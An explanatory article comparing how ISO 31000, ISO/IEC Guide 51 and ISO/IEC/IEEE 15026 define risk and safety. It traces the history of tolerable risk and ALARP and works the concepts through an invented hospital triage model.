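# Risk and Safety in ISO 31000 and ISO 15026, and Their Use for AI Systems

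## What risk and safety mean in the standards

ISO 31000 is an international standard on how organisations manage risk. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 is a series of standards on assurance, which means giving people justified grounds to believe a claim about a system or software. Neither deals with a particular technology or is a safety standard in the narrow sense, but regulators, standards committees and AI developers have drawn on both, along with an older tradition of safety engineering, to decide when an AI system can be called safe.

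Safety engineers use "risk" to mean how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO 31000 defines the word more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and that effect can be welcome. Anyone who reads that an AI system's risk is "acceptable" therefore needs to know which meaning the writer intended and who accepted the risk.

### Who writes standards, and what force they have

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, with members in more than 170 countries (ISO, 2026). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) writes standards for electrical and electronic technology, and the two publish many documents jointly. The 15026 series carries both their names and that of IEEE, a professional association of engineers whose volunteers also write standards. None of the three is a government or a regulator. Experts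 in technical committees draft each standard, and the national members vote on it.

In Europe, CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, brings together the national standards bodies of 34 countries, and CENELEC does the same for the electrotechnical field. The EU officially recognises both. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*, once they publish a European standard, every member must adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standard. ISO has no equivalent rule. Using a European standard remains voluntary for companies.

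What a company gains by following a standard depends on the type of standard. ISO 31000 is guidance, meaning advice worded with "should". ISO states on its page for *Risk management* (2018) that the standard "cannot be used for certification purposes". Until the end of 2025, the International Accreditation Forum brought together the bodies that accredit certifiers. Its *Certification to ISO 31000:2009, Risk management* (2017) ruled out accredited certificates for the previous edition and called any certification a misuse of the standard. ISO would therefore not recognise an AI company's ISO 31000 certificate.

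By contrast, drafters word a requirements standard so that an outside auditor can check an organisation against it and issue a certificate. The best-known example is ISO 9001, on quality management, whose full title is *Quality management systems – Requirements*. Wright (2026), in *ISO launches update to 9001 quality management standard for a new era*, reported its new edition in September 2026. The certificate covers how an organisation runs its affairs, not any individual product.

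A harmonised standard has legal effect. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a law, and later cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows the cited standard, authorities presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. About 30% of CEN-CENELEC's standards began with such a request. The presumption comes from the citation, so an ISO standard that has not been cited does not carry it, however strict it is. When the AI Act was still a proposal, Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, expected harmonised standards to play a key role in it because AI providers could show compliance by following them.

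Most of these documents share a definition of safety that comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is written for people who write standards. ISO and IEC issue it so that committees working on very different products use the same vocabulary. A guide needs the approval of at least 75% of the members who vote. Manufacturers will mostly encounter Guide 51's definitions in product standards whose drafters followed it.

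### A triage model

An invented example will help with the definitions. A hospital uses a machine-learning model to rank the patients in its emergency department by urgency, and staff treat those at the top of the list first. The department sees 50,000 patients a year. In 1 visit in 10,000 the model dangerously under-ranks someone: a patient who needs treatment at once lands far down the list. That makes 5 patients a year. One in five of these dies. The risk of death from under-ranking is therefore

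1/10,000 × 1/5 = 1/50,000 per visit,

or one death a year on average. If the errors strike independently, more than one year in three will pass without any such death, so a quiet year tells the hospital rather little.

The triage model is a learning-based system. Its developers give it the records of past patients, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its rankings fit those records. For conventional software, someone specifies what the program must do, programmers implement it, and testers check the program against the specification. A conventional triage program might contain a rule that chest pain with low blood pressure goes to the top. Nobody writes such rules for the model, and it has no full specification because nobody can write out what "urgent" means for every patient who might arrive. The model's behaviour depends on the data, so if the records include few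 young women with heart attacks, it may rank such women badly even if the code has no faults. Retraining on newer records changes the behaviour again, so the figure of 1 in 10,000 holds only for the version the hospital measured. These properties fit poorly with some assumptions in existing standards. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) observes that ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, implicitly treats a system as safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent.

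### Risk as harm

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), the current edition of Guide 51, defines hazard and risk in terms of harm. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm"; here, the hazard is that the model can put an urgent patient low on the list. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of ...".

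ISO/IEC include in the probability of harm the exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the hospital, every patient whom the model ranks is exposed, and the event happens once in 10,000 visits. Four of the five under-ranked patients survive because the harm is avoided or limited, perhaps by a nurse who notices them in time. Some of those four may still suffer lasting injury, which is also harm, so the 1 in 50,000 risk of death understates the whole risk. The definition requires a "combination" but does not specify how to add a death to a stroke that the patient survives.

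Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. If the hospital has already taken every measure it intends to take against under-ranking, the residual risk of death is 1 in 50,000. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. ISO/IEC treat "acceptable risk" as a synonym. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

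The figure of 1 in 50,000 is therefore not enough to show whether the triage model is safe. That also depends on the tolerable level of risk, which has to come from outside the model and its test results. If that level were lower than 1 in 50,000, the model would be unsafe in the sense of Guide 51 even if it got thousands of other patients treated sooner. Its benefits could count only earlier, when somebody decided how much risk to tolerate from a triage system.

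ISO/IEC also warn drafters about the word "safe". The public often takes it to mean protected from all hazards, whereas the guide describes it as protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. ISO/IEC advise against using "safe" or "safety" as an adjective where a plainer one will do, and prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". The guide's description leaves out hazards that nobody has recognised. If the model ranks a group of patients badly and nobody thought to check that group, the hospital has not recognised the hazard and will underestimate the probability of harm.

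### Risk as an effect on objectives

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The vocabulary standard ISO 31073 (ISO, 2022) repeats this definition and explains its terms. An objective is a "result to be achieved". Uncertainty is a complete or partial lack of information. An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and may be positive, negative or both.

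Suppose the hospital has three objectives for its model: fewer avoidable deaths, shorter waits and a balanced budget. A death from under-ranking is a deviation from the first objective, so ISO 31000's definition of risk includes the harm that Guide 51 covers. It also includes the chance that the model overruns its budget, although nobody gets hurt, and the chance that waits fall further than planned.

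The definitions also differ in who sets the limit. Guide 51 refers to the values of society. Under ISO 31000, the organisation specifies how much risk, and of what type, it may or may not take, and sets its own risk criteria, which it uses to judge whether a risk matters. It should consider its obligations and the views of stakeholders, which for a hospital would include patients, but the decision remains its own. The options for risk treatment, ISO's term for anything done about a risk, therefore include "taking or increasing the risk in order to pursue an opportunity". Guide 51 has no equivalent, because the measures it covers only remove hazards or reduce risks.

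A hospital can express the harm-based definition of risk in terms of the objective-based one by adopting the objective that no patient shall die through under-ranking. Its risk is then the probability and severity of such deaths. If the hospital does not adopt that objective, the translation fails, even though a patient who dies has still been harmed. ISO says that its vocabulary is for risks "faced by organizations" and that specialist terms may need to replace it where appropriate, so safety engineers can keep the harm-based definition without contradicting ISO. ISO also says that objectives relate to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties, so the objective-based definition can take account of patients, though less directly than the harm-based one.

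A third vocabulary mixes the two. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the first part of the 15026 series, uses ISO's definition of risk with a note that narrows it to negative effects. It describes risk by the severity and likelihood of an "adverse consequence", which can be harm or another loss, such as the loss of assets through a security breach. It also takes the term "tolerable risk" from Guide 51 and changes the definition of risk treatment to match. Risk treatment is a process to "modify risk" in ISO 31073, but here it is a process to "eliminate risk or reduce it to a tolerable level", so it no longer includes ISO's option of taking more risk.

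| Term | ISO/IEC, Guide 51 | ISO, ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC/IEEE, 15026-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | "potential source of harm" | no entry; nearest term "risk source" | no entry; nearest terms "risk source" and "dangerous condition" |
| Harm | injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | no entry; nearest term "consequence" | no entry; one kind of "adverse consequence" |
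| Risk | "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" | "effect of uncertainty on objectives" | as in ISO 31000, with the focus on negative effects |
| Residual risk | "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented" | no entry | "risk remaining after risk treatment" |
| Tolerable risk | level of risk accepted in a given context on the current values of society | no entry | as in Guide 51 |
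| Safety | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | no entry | no entry |

### Where "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" comes from

The definition of safety comes from entry 3.14 of Guide 51, not from ISO 31000 or ISO 15026.

ISO 31000 defines eight terms: risk, risk management, stakeholder, risk source, event, consequence, likelihood and control. The word "safety" does not appear in its clauses. The closest it comes to tolerable risk is a step in risk treatment where the organisation decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable", a word the standard does not define. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1 defines tolerable risk, citing Guide 51 as the source, but has no entry for safety. According to 15026-1, ISO 31000 and ISO 31073 use both "tolerable risk" and "acceptable risk" without defining either. This is slightly inaccurate for ISO 31000, since only "acceptable" appears in the 2018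 text.

The confusion probably arises because 15026-1 puts ISO's definition of risk a page away from Guide 51's definition of tolerable risk, so a reader can combine the two. Safety bodies also borrow from ISO 31000. *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), repeats its definition word for word.

The meaning of safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" depends on how risk is defined. Under the harm-based definition, safety concerns harm to people, property and the environment. Under ISO's definition, a hospital whose triage model badly overran its budget would have a safety problem. Similarly, 15026-1 keeps the wording of "tolerable risk", but the risk may be a purely economic loss.

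Other definitions of safety use different adjectives for risk. Electropedia, IEC's online vocabulary, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and Koopman and Widen quote "absence of unreasonable risk" from ISO 26262. The adjectives matter less than the definition of harm, which in ISO 26262 includes only physical injury to people, while in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, it also includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals.

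These definitions were all in force in December 2026. IEC still builds on Guide 51 and published a supplement to it in March, *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026). ISO 31000 is the one being revised. The committee draft of its third edition, ISO's *Risk management*, went to ballot on 7 January 2026, and the comment period has since closed. ISO intends the new edition to replace the 2018 edition.

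## Safety becomes a matter of tolerable risk, 1949–1999

Older safety law often required employers to remove a danger outright. Britain's Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a note on the leading case by the legal charity CASCAIDr, this duty was absolute. An owner who broke it could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to prevent the breach.

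In 1949 the Court of Appeal had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant in a case that a miner's widow had brought against the National Coal Board. Lord Justice Asquith held that the term was narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and is excused only if the sacrifice outweighs the risk so far that there is "a gross disproportion between them". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should be given. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, based its guidance for inspectors on these two passages.

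Under this test, people can still die in a mine that is operating lawfully. But the test favours the miner, because the owner must take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it is worth, and has to prove that the cost is disproportionate to avoid taking it. Parliament put the same phrase into the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which obliges employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers mostly use another version, "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and HSE applies the same tests to both.

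The American scientist William Lowrance defined safety in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976): "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." He distinguished measuring a risk, which is empirical work, from the political and moral judgment of whether it is acceptable, which people often confuse with measurement. The judgment about a machine's risks can change even if the machine stays the same.

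Neither the court nor Lowrance gave a number. The *Edwards* test also set no upper limit on risk, so the owner of an extremely dangerous mine could in principle pass it if the mine was ruinously expensive to improve.

### Three regions of risk

HSE closed the gap by setting an upper limit on tolerable risk. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992, after public comment and an inquiry into a station at Hinkley Point.

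HSE distinguished there between a "tolerable" risk and an "acceptable" one. People accept a risk when they take it pretty well as it is, but they tolerate it when they live with it for some benefit, confident that somebody is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible. This distinction gives three regions of risk, which HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended from nuclear power to workplace hazards in general.

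| Region | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | What the regulator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save for exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | Take every further measure whose cost is not grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in 1 million | below 1 in 1 million | Keep up good practice; usually nothing more |

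HSE based the figures largely on risks that people already ran. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE divided this by ten for the public, and the result, 1 in 10,000, happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the yearly risk of being electrocuted at home.

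Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry generally but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, reasoning that a new station could meet it.

The upper limits matter less in practice than the diagram suggests, and HSE conceded that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death in British construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit for workers. Accidents that kill many people at once cause more alarm than the risk to each individual would suggest, so HSE added a separate criterion for them. An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

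An operator must reduce every risk as low as reasonably practicable, including those in the bottom region. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reissued in October 2025, separates this legal duty from the three regions. A risk can be broadly acceptable even if the operator has skipped a cheap precaution, or unacceptable even after the operator has done everything practicable. The regulator uses the regions mainly to decide where to direct its attention.

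### The triage model and a second check

If each patient of the hospital with the triage model visits once a year, the risk of death from under-ranking is 1 in 50,000 a year. This is a fifth of the upper limit for the public and twenty times the lower one, so the model falls in the middle region. HSE set these limits with large industrial plants in mind, whose neighbours may get little in return for the risk, so a health regulator might reasonably choose other limits for patients.

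Some patients face a higher risk than the average. Someone with a chronic illness who comes six times a year has a risk of about 1 in 8,300, above the upper limit. If the one death a year always occurred among the same 2,000 patients, because the training records included few people like them, their risk would be 1 in 2,000. HSE accounts for such differences by assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed, and uses several hypothetical people where different groups face the hazard.

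Now suppose a nurse could look again at every ranking, and that this second check would halve the deaths, from one a year to one every two years. To apply the test of gross disproportion with numbers, the hospital needs a money value for the benefit. British regulators use the "value of preventing a fatality", which UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), a guide for pipeline operators, puts at about £2.5 million in 2025 money. The figure is not the price of a particular person's life. It adds up what many people would pay for a small reduction in risk: at £1 million, HSE's figure in 2001, the average person would pay about £10 to lower the chance of death by 1 in 100,000. For the second check,

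benefit = 0.5 deaths a year × £2.5 million = £1.25 million a year.

If the check takes three minutes and a nurse costs £40 an hour, 50,000 visits a year need 2,500 hours of nursing time, which costs £100,000. This is 8% of the benefit, so the hospital must introduce the check.

Suppose instead that only a senior doctor could catch these errors, and that each check took fifteen minutes at £120 an hour. The cost would rise to £1.5 million a year, 1.2 times the benefit. The check would now fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The *Edwards* test would still require it, because a ratio of 1.2 is hardly a gross disproportion.

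No court has fixed the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, and HSE has no formula for it. The usual rules of thumb come, as ONR notes, from evidence that John Locke, a former director general of HSE, gave at the Sizewell inquiry. He suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. With a factor of 2, the hospital would have to spend up to £2.5 million a year on the check, and with a factor of 10, up to £12.5 million. Its risk of 1 in 50,000 lies between the low and higher public risks, so the hospital would have to argue for a particular factor. It could not argue that it is unable to afford the check, because HSE ignores an operator's ability to pay so that all operators face the same standard.

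The sum is less precise than it looks. It leaves out patients who survive with lasting injuries, and HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* would count preventing those injuries as a further benefit. It also depends on the estimate of one death a year. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a cost that exceeds the chosen limit by less than that is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. If the nurses doing the check leave other patients waiting, the hospital also has to consider the risk to those patients.

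HSE's worked example shows how much a low probability can reduce the benefit of preventing an accident. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people and injure 340, but analysts expect it only once in 100,000 years. Over the plant's 25-year life, preventing it is worth £9,283 at 2003 values. Even with a factor of 10, the company need spend only about £93,000. HSE thinks society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each. Multiplying probability by deaths does not reflect this, so the choice of factor has to account for it.

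For these reasons HSE does not let an operator rely on the calculation alone. An operator normally starts from established good practice and may not use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid it. If emergency departments already treated a second check as good practice, the hospital would need to adopt it or show that an alternative worked at least as well. ONR finds good practice less helpful for novel systems, where it is usually only the starting point for a fuller argument. A hospital among the first to use such a model would usually need to make that fuller argument.

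With the check in place, the risk falls to 1 in 100,000, which is still in the middle region, so the hospital must consider further measures. The next measure that halves the deaths will prevent only one death every four years, a benefit of £625,000 a year. Each further measure brings a smaller benefit and usually costs more. The duty ends when no remaining measure passes the test, and resumes when a better or cheaper one becomes available.

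### How Guide 51 came to say "not tolerable"

ISO and IEC adopted the same general idea in stages in Guide 51. The first edition (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The second (1999) shortened this to "freedom from unacceptable risk". It also stated outright that there can be no absolute safety and that a product can only be relatively safe.

The 1999 edition defined "tolerable risk", but its definition of safety used "unacceptable", which it did not define. The third edition, of 2014, corrected this by replacing "unacceptable" with "not tolerable", the present wording. It also dropped the word "physical" before "injury" in the definition of harm.

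The 2014 edition of Guide 51 treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, so the change of adjective did not bring in HSE's distinction between them. A British safety engineer and a standards committee can therefore use the same word and mean different things. For HSE, a risk below the upper limit is tolerable only if the operator has also done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. Under Guide 51, a product is safe once its risk is at the level society accepts. The two positions are closer than the definitions alone suggest, because in 1999 ISO and IEC also advised committees to weigh cost and benefit to the user when setting the tolerable level, and to review it as technology improves. But that advice is about how committees choose the level, and it puts no continuing duty on a manufacturer whose product already meets it.

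### From a tolerable risk to an integrity level

To design a shutdown valve, an engineer has to translate a tolerable level of risk into a requirement for how reliable the valve must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, whose first edition IEC published between 1998 and 2000, sets out how to do this. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) cites this step as the way engineers turn an "acceptable" risk into target probabilities of dangerous failure.

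Take a reactor vessel that would burst and kill an operator once in 20 years if nothing protected it, a frequency of 0.05 a year. The company decides that it can tolerate this event once in 100,000 years. That is stricter than HSE's limit for workers, because the operator faces other hazards on the site and all of them have to fit under the limit together. The required risk reduction is

0.05 ÷ 0.00001 = 5,000.

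An automatic shutdown system that provides all of the vessel's required risk reduction must fail on no more than 1 in 5,000 of the occasions when it is needed, a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Corresponding risk reduction | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
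|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The shutdown system therefore needs level 3. If the company adds a mechanical relief valve that works nine times out of ten and fails independently of the shutdown system, the valve reduces the risk by a factor of 10. The shutdown system then has to reduce it by a factor of only 500, so level 2 is enough. For comparison, the hospital's second check reduces deaths by a factor of 2, and the lowest level begins at a factor of 10.

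The low-demand column is for functions that are needed no more than once a year. For functions that act more often or continuously, engineers count dangerous failures per hour. The upper bound for level 4, 10⁻⁸ an hour, equals one dangerous failure in about 11,400 years of operation. Nobody can test a single device for that long, so engineers calculate the figure from the failure records of its components.

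This works for hardware that wears out or breaks at random, but a mistake in a specification or program is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. For such mistakes, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods of design, review and testing instead of requiring a calculated failure rate. The methods become stricter as the integrity level rises. They depend on somebody having specified the software, which later made them hard to apply to machine learning.

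Under IEC 61508, the user also decides how often an accident is tolerable, and the later steps, though precise, depend on that judgement. If the company had chosen once in 10,000 years, it would have needed to reduce the risk by a factor of 500, and level 2 would have been enough without the relief valve.

### Who decides what is tolerable

Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues had argued in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) that no single number defines acceptable risk for all purposes. Strictly speaking, they wrote, people accept options rather than risks. Each option carries risks, costs and benefits, and the choice depends on which options are available and whose values count. For example, a town may live with a chemical plant because it has no other large employer, but find the same risk intolerable if a cleaner factory would provide the same jobs.

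They also criticised setting acceptable levels of risk by the risks people already run, because this assumes that past arrangements were right. HSE's limit for workers is open to this criticism because it rests on what large groups of workers "ordinarily accepted". A roofworker may have accepted a 1 in 1,000 risk only because they could not find a safer job at the same pay.

Guide 51's phrase "the current values of society" is even more open to criticism, because it does not identify who speaks for society or how anyone would find out what its values are. It also treats society as one party, when the people who benefit from a risk may not be the people who bear it. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, has the same problem because its definition of "unreasonable risk", as Koopman and Widen quote it, depends on "valid societal moral concepts". In the hospital, managers would choose the tolerable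 level of risk and most patients would gain from shorter waits, but those who died might belong mainly to a group that the model ranks badly and that nobody consulted.

HSE acknowledged that a dam endangers the people near it while others further away share the benefits, and that once society regulates a risk, the people who bear it no longer make the judgement themselves. It answered that the final judgement belongs to the public and Parliament, who are entitled to the best technical advice, and that HSE would supply that advice. In 2001 HSE added that a tolerable risk need not be acceptable to everyone. The upper limit gives each person some protection regardless of the benefits to others, and below it costs and benefits count. EHS Today's *Agency Defines 'Unacceptable', 'Tolerable' and 'Negligible' Risks* reported that Bill Callaghan, who chaired the commission overseeing HSE, defended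 the trade-offs by saying that the commission was "not against risk", since economic activity inevitably involves it.

This is a fair reply for nuclear power, where there was a public procedure. Two public inquiries examined the question, HSE published the comments it received, and the benchmark for new stations became ten times stricter as a result. The reply is a much weaker defence of Guide 51, because national standards bodies vote on a product standard without a public inquiry or parliamentary debate. A hospital choosing a limit for its own software goes through even less procedure. The reply also deals more with who decides than with who bears the risk. An individual limit protects a badly served group only if somebody has calculated that group's risk separately.

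*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), the summary of a UK government taskforce's report, recommends that the government, instead of individual regulators, define the national standard for the tolerability of risk. The taskforce complained that regulators had become overly conservative. The government is taking forward all the taskforce's recommendations and expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, the lawyer Lloyd Nail (2025) sees important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. HSE announced in June 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors and republishing the 2001 framework, but did not intend to change the framework's principles.

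## ISO 31000 ties risk to objectives, 1995–2022

While safety committees were refining the idea of tolerable risk, a committee in Australia and New Zealand was writing a standard for managers of every kind. The two countries' standards bodies published it in 1995 as AS/NZS 4360 and issued a third edition in 2004. The standard already tied risk to objectives, defining it as the chance of something happening that would have an impact on them.

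According to the preface of Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand's *AS/NZS ISO 31000:2009*, the committee decided to promote an international standard instead of revising its own again in 2009. ISO set up a working group in 2005, which used the 2004 text as its first draft. ISO published ISO 31000 in 2009 together with a vocabulary, Guide 73, according to Help Net Security's *New risk management ISO standard*.

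The working group kept the Australian process for managing risk but changed the definition of risk. The word had referred to the chance of an event, and it now meant the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", or how uncertainty affects somebody's plans. The Australian and New Zealand committee had included about twenty bodies, among them associations of engineers, internal auditors, lawyers and mining companies, but no trade union or patients' organisation.

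### Effects, uncertainty and likelihood

ISO attached five notes to the definition in 2009, including those that explain an effect as a deviation from the expected and uncertainty as a lack of information. ISO does not define "the expected", so it is hard to decide whether a death counts as an effect. If the hospital expects the statistical average of one death a year from under-ranking, a year with exactly one death involves no deviation. If it expects to meet its objective, which might be no deaths, that same death is a deviation. The definition reliably includes harm only on the second reading.

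The missing information can concern an event, its consequences or its likelihood. The hospital does not know which patient the model will under-rank next, whether that patient will die, or whether the error rate of 1 in 10,000 still holds. Two hospitals with the same software can therefore face different levels of uncertainty if only one has tested it on its own patients.

ISO chose the word "likelihood" because English speakers often understand "probability" as a purely mathematical term. A likelihood can be objective or subjective, and it can be expressed in numbers or words. An error rate the hospital has measured counts as a likelihood, and so does a manager's opinion that errors are "unlikely".

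The second edition, of 2018, kept the definition and cut the notes to three. A marked-up comparison of the two editions, distributed by the Slovenian standards institute SIST (2018), shows that ISO removed the note on uncertainty and the examples of objectives, one of which was "health and safety". ISO described the changes as streamlining. The vocabulary standard ISO 31073, which replaced Guide 73 in 2022, includes the explanation of uncertainty again. In its introduction, ISO (2022) explains that the standard's terms are broader than those in other documents because organisations increasingly manage opportunities as well as threats.

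### The process, applied to the triage model

The hospital would apply the 2018 edition's process roughly as follows (ISO, 2018). It first settles the scope, perhaps the model's use for adult patients over the next year. It then examines its internal context, including staff, budget and culture, and its external context, including the law, the vendor contract and patients' expectations. Next it sets its risk criteria, including how it will measure likelihood and consequences and how much risk it may take. Suppose it sets a limit of one death from under-ranking every two years.

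To identify risks, staff look for anything that might help or hinder the hospital in achieving its objectives, whether or not the hospital controls the source. They should consider the limits of their knowledge and the "biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved". Someone might notice at this step that the training records include few young women with heart attacks. The 2009 edition also contains a warning that later steps will leave out any risk that staff miss here. Under that edition, staff should also look for the risks of not pursuing an opportunity. Without the model, for example, some urgent patients might wait longer behind people who arrived first.

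Analysis means working out the likelihood and consequences of each risk, given the controls already in place. The hospital estimates one death a year. It should record its confidence in that figure and its assumptions. ISO accepts a description in words where numbers are unavailable, and recommends combining several techniques for severe events that are hard to quantify.

In the evaluation step, the hospital compares the result, one death a year, with its criteria and finds that it is twice the limit. ISO lists five decisions that may follow: do nothing further, consider treatment, analyse the risk further, maintain existing controls, or reconsider the objectives. If the hospital decides to treat the risk, it has seven options, which it can combine.

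| Treatment option in ISO 31000:2018 | What the hospital might do | Patients' risk of death from under-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Switch the model off | Ends, though nurses will make ranking errors of their own |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Use the model for children too, to shorten their waits | Rises |
| Remove the risk source | Let nurses rank the types of patient that the model ranks badly | Falls |
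| Change the likelihood | Have the model retrained on more varied records | Falls |
| Change the consequences | Re-examine waiting patients every 20 minutes | Falls |
| Share the risk, for example through contracts or insurance | Insure against claims | Unchanged |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Read the analysis and carry on | Unchanged |

The hospital then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treats it again. Staff continue monitoring because a treatment may not work as planned or may create new risks. For a learning-based system, this would include remeasuring the error rate after each retraining. Staff record and report the results, and may return to any earlier step.

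Throughout the process, the hospital should consult its stakeholders, including patients. In the 2009 edition, consultation affects a decision through influence rather than power, and is an input to decision making, "not joint decision making".

### The vendor buys insurance

In the United States, operational risk management grew out of both industrial safety and the purchase of insurance, according to *The New International Standard on the Practice of Risk Management* (Gjerdrum and Peter, 2011). Many organisations ran hazard identification, workers' compensation and insurance as parts of one programme. A manager who had to limit the cost of accidents could try to prevent them, insure against them, or do both.

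Suppose now that the company that sells the triage model must pay £1 million for half of the deaths, because the other families do not sue or do not win. With one death a year, claims cost it £500,000 a year on average. It has £1.5 million in reserve, so two successful claims in one year would bankrupt it. If claims arise independently, the chance of two or more in a year is

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

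The vendor buys a policy that pays every claim, for a premium of £600,000 a year.

| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's average yearly cost | £500,000 | £600,000 |
| Chance that claims bankrupt the vendor in a given year | 9% | almost none |
| Patients' risk of death from under-ranking, per visit | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The vendor has treated its risk successfully under ISO 31000's definition. It pays £100,000 a year more for the insurance policy than its average claims, but uncertainty about claims now hardly affects its objective of staying in business. The risk is unchanged under Guide 51's definition, because the policy alters neither the probability nor the severity of harm to patients.

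Insurance can also make the vendor less willing to improve the model. Retraining it on better records would halve the deaths and cost £400,000 a year. Without insurance, retraining would save the vendor £250,000 a year in claims and cut its yearly chance of bankruptcy from 9% to under 3%, which might well persuade it to retrain. With insurance, retraining would save at most £300,000, if the insurer halved the premium, so on financial grounds alone the vendor would leave the model as it is. Under the British test of gross disproportion, preventing half a death a year is worth £1.25 million, about three times the cost, so anyone subject to that duty would plainly have to retrain the model. An insurer could give the vendor a stronger reason to retrain by refusing to cover the model until it did.

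ISO advises the vendor to base its reasons for a treatment on its obligations and stakeholders' views as well as on economic considerations. The 2009 edition was more specific. Standards Australia and Standards New Zealand reproduce a sentence from it advising organisations to consider how far risks are tolerable when other parties bear them and the organisation benefits. In 2018 ISO replaced this with general advice to take account of "actual and perceived consequences to external and internal stakeholders". A vendor that forgot about patients would be disregarding either edition, but neither indicates how much weight to give patients' deaths against the vendor's costs. If the vendor has to retrain the model under medical-device law, that requirement comes from the law rather than from ISO 31000.

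### When safety is one of the objectives

Once the vendor adopts the objective that no patient shall die because of under-ranking, the insurance no longer treats the risk, since a payment to the family does not reduce the deviation from that objective. To reduce this risk, the vendor has to change the model, change how hospitals use it, or withdraw it.

The mining company Rio Tinto commits itself in this way. It has a general scheme for deciding how much risk it is willing to take, but its *Risk management standard* requires managers to keep health and safety risks "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". The company applies the stricter tradition of safety engineering to one class of risk inside a framework that covers them all. It also notes that its appetite for risk may change and that its leaders need to review it.

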